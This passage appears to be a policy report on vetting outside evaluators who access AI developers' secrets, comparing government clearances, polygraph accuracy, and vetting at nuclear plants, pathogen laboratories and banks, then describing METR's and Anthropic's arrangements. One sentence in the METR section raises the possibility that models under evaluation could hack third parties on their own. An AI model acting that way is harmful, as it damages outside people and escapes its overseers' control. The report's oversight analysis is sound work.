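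Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that companies would need specialised security officers, outside advisers and continuous monitoring of staff, and that overly strict rules could slow research and put off talented people. The experts they consulted ranked government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place them among the ten most important priorities. The expense would be a greater burden for a small nonprofit than for Google.

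Delay is a more serious problem. A contractor's Top Secret case takes eight months, but the government has about a month to test a new model. Evaluators would therefore need clearances long before anyone knew which model they would examine. A developer that discovered an unexpected danger also couldn't quickly bring in the best expert on it if that person had no clearance.

It is also unclear how far a clearance requirement would extend. The NSA's proposals already cover theoretical mathematics, where governments have rarely required clearances. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for Americans. These problems count against requiring a clearance for everything a developer wants to keep secret, but they don't weaken the case for clearing someone who needs a classified threat report.

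### Three ways to extend state vetting

The government could vet the people who see private companies' AI secrets through contracts, a new legal category of protected information, or a background check that doesn't grant a clearance.

| | What the law would need | What it would cover | Who would control access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Mostly existing law | Work done for the government | The agency, for classified material |
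| New category of AI information | An act of Congress that survives constitutional challenge | Whatever Congress defines, such as weights | The state |
| State check without a clearance | Authority to investigate people and share the results | People with access to sensitive company information | The company, unless Congress decided otherwise |

A contract is the simplest way to bring an outside evaluator's work under the clearance system. If an agency hires an evaluator to study a model, it can classify her findings because she produced them for the government, and it can sponsor her clearance. When a contractor finds information that may need classifying, Executive Order 13526 requires them to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Congress could also make vetting a condition of selling AI to the military. Gekker and colleagues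 cite Section 1627 of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026 as a possible basis for such rules.

A contract doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign it, and it doesn't cover a developer's other secrets unless its terms say so. It also makes the agency the evaluator's client. If she thinks the agency has classified a finding only to avoid embarrassment, she can challenge the decision inside the government and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The order forbids retaliation against her for this, but she can't publish the finding while the challenge is pending.

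A new category would be much more ambitious. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a classification system for AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. They argue that Congress would have to pass a law, because courts don't let agencies claim such sweeping powers without clear authority. The law would then face First Amendment problems, because stopping researchers from publishing their own work is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

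Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Congress could therefore protect weights with less legal risk than it could protect training methods. That would be awkward, because protecting training methods depends more on vetting than protecting weights does. The law is also unsettled. In the 1990s a federal district court treated the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption software as speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the case.

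Property rights are another obstacle. As Lawfare explains, the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that trade secrets can count as private property, which the Constitution bars the government from taking without compensation. A law that only limited who could see a company's weights would probably be easier to defend than one that forced the company to reveal them. Even so, a nuclear-style law would greatly change oversight. Developers can now admit any evaluator they trust, subject to export rules, but such a law could make it a crime to show that evaluator the weights without the state's permission.

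The third option comes closer to providing what companies lack. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the state could carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Nuclear plants and some laboratories already rely on state checks of this kind.

Even with the consent of the person under investigation, an agency would need legal authority to investigate people for private companies, search restricted records and pass on a result. Congress would also have to decide whether to let a company learn the reasons for a bad result or only the result itself. Courts seldom question the refusal of a clearance, so it would matter whether the law gave people a real right of appeal. Congress could let ordinary judges review these decisions. It could also open the check to foreign nationals.

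Under the third option, the virologist would not have to promise the government lifelong secrecy. She would still sign a contract with the developer and negotiate with it over what she could publish. But she would need a clearance to see the NSA's classified benchmark.

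## How well does vetting find people who would leak or steal?

Extending state vetting to AI evaluators is worthwhile only if it keeps out people who would leak or steal. Nobody has measured how well it would do this. Most of the evidence comes from cases of Americans who spied on their own government, usually after passing its vetting.

### The espionage record

The US Defense Department founded PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security, in 1986, after the Navy learned that a radioman named John Walker had spied on it for about 20 years. The centre keeps a database of known cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 Americans in it, all of whom committed espionage or a closely related offence.

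| When they began | People | Held a clearance at the time | Held none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 |

About two-thirds of the spies held a clearance when they began. People with clearances are the ones who can reach secrets, so they would make up most spies even if vetting worked very well. Millions of others with clearances never spied, so the two-thirds figure isn't a failure rate for vetting. The share of spies with clearances has fallen since 1990, partly because the authorities now prosecute more kinds of offence as espionage, including some export violations.

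Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 had an accomplice with access and 10 relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs. Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a stenography firm in Washington, took home secret congressional testimony that he was supposed to destroy.

All 138 people with clearances had passed at least one investigation before they began, and many probably had no plan to spy at that point. According to Fischer, in *Espionage*, none of about 30 convicted spies interviewed for Project Slammer, a US intelligence research programme, had taken a position of trust intending to betray it. Convicted spies have reasons to say this, and the interviewers didn't ask them all the same questions. But other evidence is consistent with their accounts. Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, started spying three years after he joined (DOJ Office of the Inspector General,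 *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, 2007). Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, also thinks people more often turn to spying after they are hired than join with hidden plans to spy.

Some spies, though, are recruited before they apply for the job, and an entry check is supposed to catch them. Cuba recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the top analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years. The check may have worked against Glenn Shriver, who took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA. He was arrested in 2010 for lying about those contacts, before he had seen any secrets.

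Three later failures had little in common:

- Aldrich Ames, a career CIA officer, sold Moscow the names of American agents for nine years, as Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, describes. He passed two polygraph tests in that time, and the CIA was slow to investigate his sudden wealth. The repeat checks failed.
- Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents on its surveillance programmes in 2013. He acted out of conviction, so there was no foreign paymaster or unexplained money to find. The agency's computers also let him collect files far beyond what his job required, which no background check could have prevented.
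- Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. Supervisors had noticed him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but some of them kept what they knew from security officials.

Whether vetting failed in Snowden's case depends partly on whether the public should have known about the surveillance programmes he revealed. The same question would arise if an AI evaluator leaked proof of a developer's misconduct.

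### Ten spies among 10,000 people

Even a fairly accurate test performs badly when it is used to find something very rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. They all take a polygraph test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time.

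The examiners still have to decide how suspicious a score counts as a fail. Suppose they choose a threshold that catches 80% of the spies. At that setting, about 16% of loyal employees fail too:

- Spies who fail: 80% × 10 = 8
- Loyal employees who fail: 16% × 9,990 = 1,598
- Everyone who fails: 8 + 1,598 = 1,606
- Chance that a person who fails is a spy: 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5%, or about 1 in 200

If the examiners made the test harder to fail, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The test would give the correct result for more than 99.5% of the people who took it, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for about 99.9%.

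Real polygraph tests are probably worse than this. The median accuracy index in the National Research Council's laboratory data was 0.86, and nearly all of those experiments asked about one specific incident, such as a staged theft. Screening questions are vaguer, and a foreign service can train its spies to beat the test. The council concluded that polygraphs aren't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

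With the same error rates, a test of 200 AI evaluators, one of whom wants to steal secrets, would have an 80% chance of catching that person. It would also flag 16% of the other 199, or about 32 honest evaluators.

| | 10,000 employees, 10 spies | 200 evaluators, 1 thief |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged, on average | 8 | 0.8 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,598 | 32 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 1 in 200 | 1 in 41 |
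| Chance that a person who passes is guilty | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 840 |

The test does reduce the risk posed by each person who passes from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 840. But if developers excluded everyone it flagged, they would lose a sixth of the evaluators. They could instead investigate all 33 or so, which is far more practical than investigating 1,606, but it would be hard to know when to stop investigating. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the council points out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

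One thief in 200 is also a pessimistic assumption. If it were true of the 4.2 million Americans eligible for clearances in 2019, more than 21,000 of them would be spies or thieves. Some spies certainly go undetected, but PERSEREC's database lists only 209 people over nearly 70 years. If fewer of the evaluators were thieves, an even larger share of the people flagged would be innocent.

### Why a background investigation is different

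The polygraph's error rates (flagging 16% of honest people and missing 20% of spies) may not apply to background investigations. Those figures come mainly from experiments in which researchers knew who was lying. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on background investigations, in which investigators examine a group of people without knowing which of them are spies.

A polygraph examiner infers deception from signs such as heart rate, while a background investigator checks facts. The investigator is probably much better at exposing a false identity or a hidden conviction than at predicting how an honest 30-year-old will behave after a divorce. Any doubt counts against an applicant, so adjudicators knowingly turn away many people who would never have leaked or stolen anything, and a refusal is not an accusation of spying.

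Spies are so rare that an investigation catching most of them would probably refuse more loyal people than spies. Suppose 10 of 10,000 people are spies and an investigation catches 8 of them. For half of the people it refuses to be spies, it could wrongly refuse only 8 of the 9,990 loyal people, or 0.08%. A process based on debts, drug use and foreign relatives is unlikely to be that accurate.

Some of these warning signs are common among spies. Herbig found reports that 68 of the 209 had debt trouble and that 44 had unexplained affluence while they were spying. But the study didn't compare them with loyal people in similar jobs, so it can't show how much debt raises the risk. Wilder notes that many people show the common warning signs and that most of them never spy.

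Checks for foreign contacts can miss people who volunteer to spy. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* reports that about 75% of the Americans with clearances who were arrested for espionage over a 20-year period had either volunteered or been recruited by a close American friend who had volunteered. Many of them would have had no suspicious contact to find until they made one themselves.

### Deterrence and continuous vetting

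Vetting could be useful even if it rarely catches a spy. Someone with a serious secret may decide not to apply, and someone who already has access may behave better because of the checks. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value of this kind, since people who believe the machine works sometimes confess. But the council warned that officials who trusted polygraphs too much might neglect other precautions, and that agencies could lose skilled staff who feared a false result.

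The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) found that convicted spies did not see security procedures other than the polygraph as obstacles, according to a passage quoted in Maschke's *Project Slammer* (2003). This is weak evidence against deterrence, because anyone the procedures had deterred would not have been among the convicted spies.

The automated checks of continuous vetting have been measured better. Among contractors, they found problems an average of about seven years before the next reinvestigation was due for people with Secret clearances, and two years and seven months before it for people with Top Secret clearances (DCSA, 2021). Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reported that in one case an alert revealed an arrest warrant for attempted murder the day after the incident.

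In part of fiscal year 2021, the system produced 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, or about 6% of those enrolled. ClearanceJobs' blog noted that about 8,000 of them had not reported the problem themselves. This is an improvement on waiting for people to report themselves, but most of the alerts concerned crime or money, and the figures don't show how many involved someone who had leaked anything. An evaluator who memorised a developer's training methods and described them to a rival would leave no trace in a credit report or a police database.

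Spies' careers seem to have become shorter. Herbig found that 37% of those who began before 1980 lasted at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1989. This is weak evidence that vetting shortened them, because FBI agents posing as foreign buyers caught several of the recent spies, and some of the longest-lasting spies who began after 1989 may not have been caught by 2015, when the data end.

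### The people missing from the data

Researchers would best measure how much vetting helps by comparing people who passed with people who failed but got the same access, but agencies don't run that experiment. When they refuse an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have stolen anything. The results also leave out people who withdraw, or who never apply because they dread the questions.

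Under the old system, an employee with serious problems could resign before the next reinvestigation, and the agency might never learn of those problems. People can also still leak secrets after they leave. Robert Hoffman retired from the Navy in 2011 and then wrote out submarine secrets from memory for FBI agents he took to be Russians.

Researchers could partly get round this by comparing borderline applicants who happened to get a strict adjudicator with similar ones who got a lenient one. They would have to count ordinary security violations, because espionage is too rare. According to Wilder, the authorities caught only 20 spies in 1984 and 1985 combined, and that was a peak for arrests.

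### The files as a target

Vetting also creates sensitive records that can be stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background investigations, announced that hackers had copied its files on 21.5 million people. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *OPM Data Breach*, 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. Some files included notes from investigators' interviews. Officials first counted about 1.1 million stolen sets of fingerprints and later raised the number to 5.6 million. The hackers had access to the system from May 2014 to April 2015, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM’s background investigation databases*.

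Such files could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach, because they list the debts, relatives and past mistakes that someone might exploit. Investigators collect these details for the same reason. Similar files on 200 AI evaluators would cover far fewer people but be more convenient to use, because every person in them would be worth approaching. A developer or nonprofit that keeps only the result of a check has less information for someone to steal, although the files will still exist wherever the investigation took place.

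### What vetting adds to limits on access

Limits on what each overseer can see and copy have a big advantage over vetting because they also work against people who decide to leak or steal after they are admitted. In a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study that Herbig summarises, a lack of access controls helped both spies and saboteurs. The Snowden case supports the same conclusion.

Suppose, for illustration, that vetting keeps out half of the people who would steal, and access limits reduce what any one person can take by 90%. Vetting alone would halve the expected loss, access limits alone would cut it to a tenth, and the two together would cut it to a twentieth. Vetting would be worth having for something as valuable as model weights, but most of the protection would come from the access limits. The real benefit of adding vetting may be smaller than in this example, because a professional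 spy who can get through a background investigation is probably also good at getting around access controls.

A long investigation would therefore add little for an evaluator who tests a model through a monitored account and can't download it. It could add more for embedded evaluators, who will remember much of what they hear. A developer can restrict them to certain projects, much as METR limits which of its own staff see confidential material, but they still have to know enough to do the job. Even for them, an investigation when they start does little to predict what they will do three years later, which is how long Hanssen had been at the FBI when he began spying. Detecting someone who changes after being hired depends more on later checks and on colleagues who notice and report odd behavior.

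## How do nuclear plants, laboratories and banks admit inspectors?

Other private businesses held dangerous or secret things that outsiders needed to examine before AI companies did. In the United States, nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and large banks must admit government inspectors, and each industry vets people in its own way. Nuclear inspectors hold security clearances, but most of the workers and bank examiners who pass these checks do not.

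### Nuclear plants

A worker at a nuclear power plant needs approval from the plant rather than the government. The main rule, section 73.56 of the federal energy regulations (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), requires the plant to have "high assurance" that anyone who enters its sensitive areas without an escort is "trustworthy and reliable". The same standard covers people who could affect the plant's safety remotely through its computers.

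The plant or its contractor confirms each applicant's identity, contacts employers from the past three years, reads the full credit history, speaks to referees who aren't close relatives and gets the applicant's criminal record from the FBI. Every applicant also takes a psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose scores raise concerns and everyone in the most critical jobs.

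A "reviewing official" at the plant then decides. Lying or hiding an arrest is enough for a refusal, but there is no complete list of disqualifying facts, so an old conviction might disqualify one applicant and not another. The rule sets no overall deadline, but the official can rely on the information for only 30 days, which discourages the plant from delaying.

If the official refuses an applicant, the plant must explain why, let the applicant respond and offer an independent review by its own management. Other plants also can't let that person into their protected areas, even with an escort, unless the person passes the full process.

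Nuclear plants keep checking people after they start work. They train staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, and they repeat the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for sensitive jobs. A manager must renew the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to relax some of these requirements. Its June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", which the NRC already treats as equivalent. It would also drop the repeat credit checks, which the NRC says add little, and allow fewer repeat criminal checks at plants that sign up for automatic FBI arrest alerts. Reactors could skip the psychological test if sabotage couldn't cause a serious release of radiation, even without guards or operators stepping in.

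Few of these rules require a clearance. A separate section of the eCFR requires one for jobs that involve classified information. Regulations published on FindLaw require a different government authorisation for some jobs that would let a person steal nuclear material. Foreign nationals can work at the plants. In February the NRC reminded operators to verify the immigration status of temporary foreign workers before giving them unescorted access, according to a summary of its *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026).

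The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets stricter rules for its own staff. Its *NRC Personnel Security Program* (2022) requires every employee to have a clearance or a temporary waiver. Resident inspectors, who work full time at a particular plant, need an L(H) clearance, which is an L clearance with the more thorough investigation that normally goes with a Q. The NRC requires this investigation because it considers the job one of "high public trust", not because resident inspectors read more secrets. They must be US citizens and have lived in the country for the past ten years, or at least long enough for investigators to cover that period. Anyone who has spent a year or more of that time abroad, except to study, can't start work on a waiver.

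Nuclear plants must admit everyone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certifies, and they don't investigate the inspectors again. The NRC's *Unescorted Access at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants, Selected Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2023) describes how the agency puts inspectors' names on a Site Access List that plants can read and accepts the federal clearance investigation in place of the plant's own. A new employee can get interim access after a shorter NRC review, and contract inspectors can qualify without a clearance.

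Section 50.70, which FindLaw also reproduces, requires the plant to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", as long as they show identification and follow the same security and radiation precautions. The plant must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

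In 1979 Wisconsin Electric tried to read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rules narrowly. It wanted inspectors at its Point Beach plant to attend an entrance meeting and then walk around with an escort, partly because it feared paying for damage they caused. If an inspector arrived at night, the company might have to call in an escort. According to the commission's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the agency's lawyers replied that an inspector who knew the site should get in at once without an escort, and that delaying inspectors at the gate longer than employees broke the rules. The lawyers accepted that the plant could require an escort for non-resident inspectors in vital, radioactive or contaminated areas.

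A nuclear plant can't reject an inspector it dislikes, although countries can under some treaties. Even if the plant reasonably believes an inspector is drunk, it must let the inspector in with an escort and immediately call the NRC's regional head.

### Pathogen laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Anyone who would have access to an agent must first pass a security risk assessment.

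The laboratory starts by naming the person as someone with a legitimate need for access. That person fills in a form and gives fingerprints, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* explains. FBI analysts then search criminal, immigration, mental health and national security records, but they don't interview neighbours or former bosses. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture makes the decision. Under the law, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* summarises, it must refuse anyone who:

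- is under indictment for, or has been convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the country unlawfully
- has a court or similar ruling of mental incapacity or dangerousness against them, or has been committed to a mental institution
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- is a citizen of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a lawful permanent resident
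- works for such a country's government or for a terrorist organisation

Officials may also refuse someone if they consider it necessary to protect public health, or if a federal agency reasonably suspects that person of terrorism or of being a foreign agent. These grounds leave more room for judgment, but most of the test relies on records. The virologist's brother in Shanghai would not count against her unless an agency had a reason to suspect her, and officials would not ask about her debts or her opinion of the government.

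Foreign nationals can pass, but they must be physically in the United States and have a valid visa or permanent residence. A work permit alone isn't enough. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher with a visa is eligible, but an Iranian colleague would need a green card. The FBI also sets up alerts for all foreign-born applicants in case their fingerprints later appear in a Homeland Security database.

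Very few people fail the security risk assessment. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) reports 88,536 completed assessments and 500 restricted people since the scheme began, or about one refusal for every 177 assessments. The Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18 people in 2024. The check may keep out more people than these figures show, because the disqualifying criteria are public and people who know they would fail may not apply. Cannabis counts as an illegal drug, and use within the past year is disqualifying.

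The assessment is also fairly quick. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that by December 2004 the FBI routinely finished within 45 days, although that figure is old. The programme can speed up a case for a good reason, such as a disease outbreak or a short visit by a prominent researcher. Approval lasts up to three years, and a second laboratory can rely on it without a new assessment. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal in writing but can't get access in the meantime.

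A records check can miss a dangerous person who has no record. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who died before he could be tried, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had a long history of psychiatric problems, but when the letters went out he had no felony conviction and had never been committed. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must now also assess their staff's suitability themselves, both before and after granting access. Government inspectors review the records of these assessments and interview staff, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on the subject.

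Those inspectors can arrive unannounced and copy records, and the laboratory has no right to turn them away. Some laboratories have asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* refers laboratories to a 2012 policy that covers these requests and how to verify an inspector's identity. Other outsiders can enter without an assessment if an approved person escorts them the whole time and they can't reach a select agent.

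### Large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. Both assign examiners to the largest banks year-round. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to these examiners.

Bank examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) go through a federal background investigation for "public trust" jobs. It covers criminal records, debts and past employment but doesn't lead to a security clearance. The OCC weighs the findings and has no short list of disqualifying facts. An examiner can start work before the investigation ends. The regional Federal Reserve Banks hire their own examiners and run their own checks. They generally give confidential information about banks only to US citizens, permanent residents on the path to citizenship, and other foreign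 nationals who declare that they intend to become citizens.

The rules on conflicts of interest are much more specific:

- **Loans.** An examiner who accepts a loan from a bank they examine can go to prison for up to a year and lose the right to be an examiner. Since 2003 the law has made exceptions for credit cards and for mortgages on the examiner's own home, if the bank offers its usual terms.
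- **Shares.** OCC examiners, their spouses and their young children can't own shares in commercial banks, though diversified funds are allowed. The Federal Reserve has similar rules.
- **Later jobs.** A senior examiner who spent at least two months of their last year in charge of examining a bank can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving. The penalties include a fine of up to $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and a ban of up to five years from working in banking.

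Bank examiners' reports, ratings and warnings are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the government, even when they describe the bank's own affairs and are in its files. An examiner who leaks them can face up to a year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act, or up to ten years for theft of government records worth more than $1,000.

The punishment for leaking confidential documents can be light in practice. Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs in 2014 and got confidential documents from a former colleague, Jason Gross. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman paid New York's state regulator $50 million. The regulator found that Goldman had let Bansal advise a bank he used to examine while he was barred from working for that bank directly.

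The rule on shares depends on examiners disclosing their holdings honestly. In 2024 Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, pleaded guilty to trading on confidential supervisory information and lying on ethics forms about his shares.

A bank can't refuse an examination or choose its examiners. If it thinks an examiner is biased or incompetent, it can complain to the agency, which decides what to do.

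| | Nuclear plants | Pathogen laboratories | Large banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The plant checks workers; the government checks inspectors | FBI, for anyone who could get hold of an agent | The federal government or a Federal Reserve Bank |
| What disqualifies | Anything that casts serious doubt on trustworthiness | Mostly a fixed list | Poor results in a background check, or a prohibited financial tie |
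| Who decides | The plant for workers, the NRC for inspectors | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | The examiner's own agency |
| How long it takes | No fixed period; inspectors can get interim access | 45 days or less in 2004 | No fixed period; work can start first |
| Is a clearance needed? | Rarely for workers; yes for NRC staff | No | Not normally |
| Can the site keep an inspector out? | No | No | No |

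### The nuclear model at an AI company

Giving inspectors the same access as ordinary employees is a useful rule for AI because inspectors' access then changes with the developer's own security restrictions. Suppose 400 employees at a developer can read its training logs, but only three can export model weights. An inspector could read the logs but not export the weights. If the developer further restricted ordinary employees' access, the inspector would face the same restrictions.

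A developer could exploit this by moving an embarrassing project to a team of six and hiding it from everyone else. The rule would work better if it gave the inspector the same access as the people working on whatever is being examined.

Escorts are less useful at an AI company than at a power plant, because an escort can see someone reach for a valve but can't see someone memorising a training method. A nuclear saboteur also has to get past barriers and armed guards and then damage equipment, while a thief at an AI company may need to copy only one file.

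The nuclear system also needs a public body to vouch for inspectors, and the White House accord provides none for the auditors that companies hire. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine industries and finds that public bodies tend to do more of the work where information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. It recommends that governments take part directly in the AI tests that need the deepest access, and leave simpler tests to private firms under public oversight. The study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. If a government vouched for AI inspectors, a developer couldn't easily keep out a troublesome one, but an official colluding with the developer could remove that inspector from the government's approved list.

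### The laboratory model

Stealing a vial of a pathogen is the closest match to stealing model weights. A thief can grow more from a tiny sample, much as a thief can copy a file, and the laboratory may not notice the loss. Yet the government lets people handle these pathogens after a records check that most evaluators could pass in weeks. A similar check for AI could cover only people who might gain access to the weights or to a model with its safeguards off. Everyone else could work through monitored accounts, the equivalent of an escort in a laboratory.

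The fixed list also protects critics, because an official who disliked an evaluator's views on AI policy would find it hard to disqualify the evaluator for them without reading one of the discretionary grounds too broadly.

But the list was designed with terrorism and crime in mind. It would exclude an Iranian evaluator on a student visa and admit a Chinese one, although American officials worry most about AI theft by China. It would also do little against an evaluator with a clean record who accepts a bribe. Congress would have to decide whether AI needs a different list of countries.

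### The banking model

A rule like the OCC's would require an evaluator to sell any shares in the developer, whereas a clearance investigation would not. AI companies would also need an equivalent of the rule on loans, perhaps one covering free computing power or early access to models that an evaluator wants for other research.

The one-year ban on later jobs is harder to copy. The United States has thousands of banks, so an examiner who can't join one of them has many others to choose from. An evaluator who has led reviews at all six companies that signed the accord would be shut out of most of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year. Some experts would refuse to evaluate anyone on those terms. Paying evaluators during the ban could solve this, and would be cheap compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation.

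The banking rule's hiring ban covers only the company under review and is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. Applied to AI companies, it would still let a rival immediately hire an evaluator for what they remember about the reviewed company's training methods.

Prison sentences may discourage leaks, but they can't reverse a leak of model weights. The secrecy they enforce can also keep people from learning about risks that affect them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its depositors couldn't see them. If AI oversight copied the banking rules in full, evaluators could find a serious danger in a model and the public might learn of it only after something went wrong.

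## How are the staff of nonprofit evaluators vetted?

A nonprofit evaluator normally vets its own staff. No public body vouches for them the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission vouches for its inspectors, and each developer can add its own checks before giving them access. METR is the best case to study because it has described its security methods, its funding and some of the terms of its agreements with developers.

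### What METR checks

In a February 2026 account of how it protects companies' secrets, METR gives the vetting of new staff one sentence, which states that it conducts "background and reference checks during hiring". METR doesn't specify how many years the checks cover, who carries them out, what would disqualify someone or whether anyone repeats them.

As a private employer in California, METR couldn't legally copy a government investigation. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, and state law generally stops background-check firms from reporting convictions more than seven years old. METR may also prefer not to publish details of its vetting that could help a spy prepare. But nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories vet staff under published criteria, so METR could probably disclose much more without weakening its checks.

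Most of the February account covers what people do after METR hires them. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and starts the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation also gets its own secret copy of METR's testing code.

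New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about ordinary slips, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a public prediction market about something they know from work. They shouldn't even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because that helps outsiders guess which models it can access. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses.

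| Measure | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|
| Background and reference checks | Malicious insiders |
| Codenames, labels and mock interviews | Carelessness |
| Project silos | Carelessness, and insiders who want secrets from other projects |
| Login keys and approved devices | Outside attackers |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Outside attackers, and insiders who copy files |

Codenames would not stop a researcher from selling what they know about the model codenamed playful-panda, since that researcher knows which company made it. The silos would limit the theft to one project, and the logs might catch someone downloading a thousand transcripts, but neither would stop a person from describing the model in conversation. Only the background and reference checks are meant to establish whether someone is likely to do that, and METR describes them in less detail than its other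 measures.

METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification. Under SOC 2, an outside accountant examines how an organisation protects its clients' data. A Type I report covers whether the protections were well designed on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. Neither type specifies how thorough a background check must be.

The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August suggest that carelessness is a danger. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had accidentally left exposed (METR, 2026). They failed, but METR treated the incident as a near miss and spent more on security. In the same post, METR reported that a first scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Checks on staff can't address that hazard either, because the model under test could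 do the damage itself.

METR's confidentiality rules can also make it harder for its staff to warn people. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they shouldn't use non-public information to comment on a company, or make sweeping claims such as that no company has a model that can do a certain task. This protects companies from gossip, but a researcher who sees something alarming has to get the warning into one of METR's official publications, where the developer may have a right to redact it.

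### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the terms in detail. Anthropic supplied company hardware, office space and access to its internal tools. It encouraged its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

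Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. It says that evaluators also work with other companies and could leak something by accident. It adds that a leak of the architecture would be especially damaging, and that the architecture is seldom relevant to risk. If the architecture becomes relevant, someone at Anthropic can explicitly approve sharing it.

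The six METR employees work under an enforceable contract and may not share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Neither the Japanese report nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) names the six, explains who chose them or mentions a background check. Anthropic may well have run one, since employers often do so before issuing company laptops.

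Anthropic has published four requirements for an evaluator, which 春夏冬 summarises as expertise, independence from the company, enough access to assess the risks properly, and freedom to publish. None of these concerns whether a person can keep a secret. Anthropic seems to rely on the contract, the small size of the team and the excluded categories to maintain confidentiality.

It also sorts evaluators into three stages:

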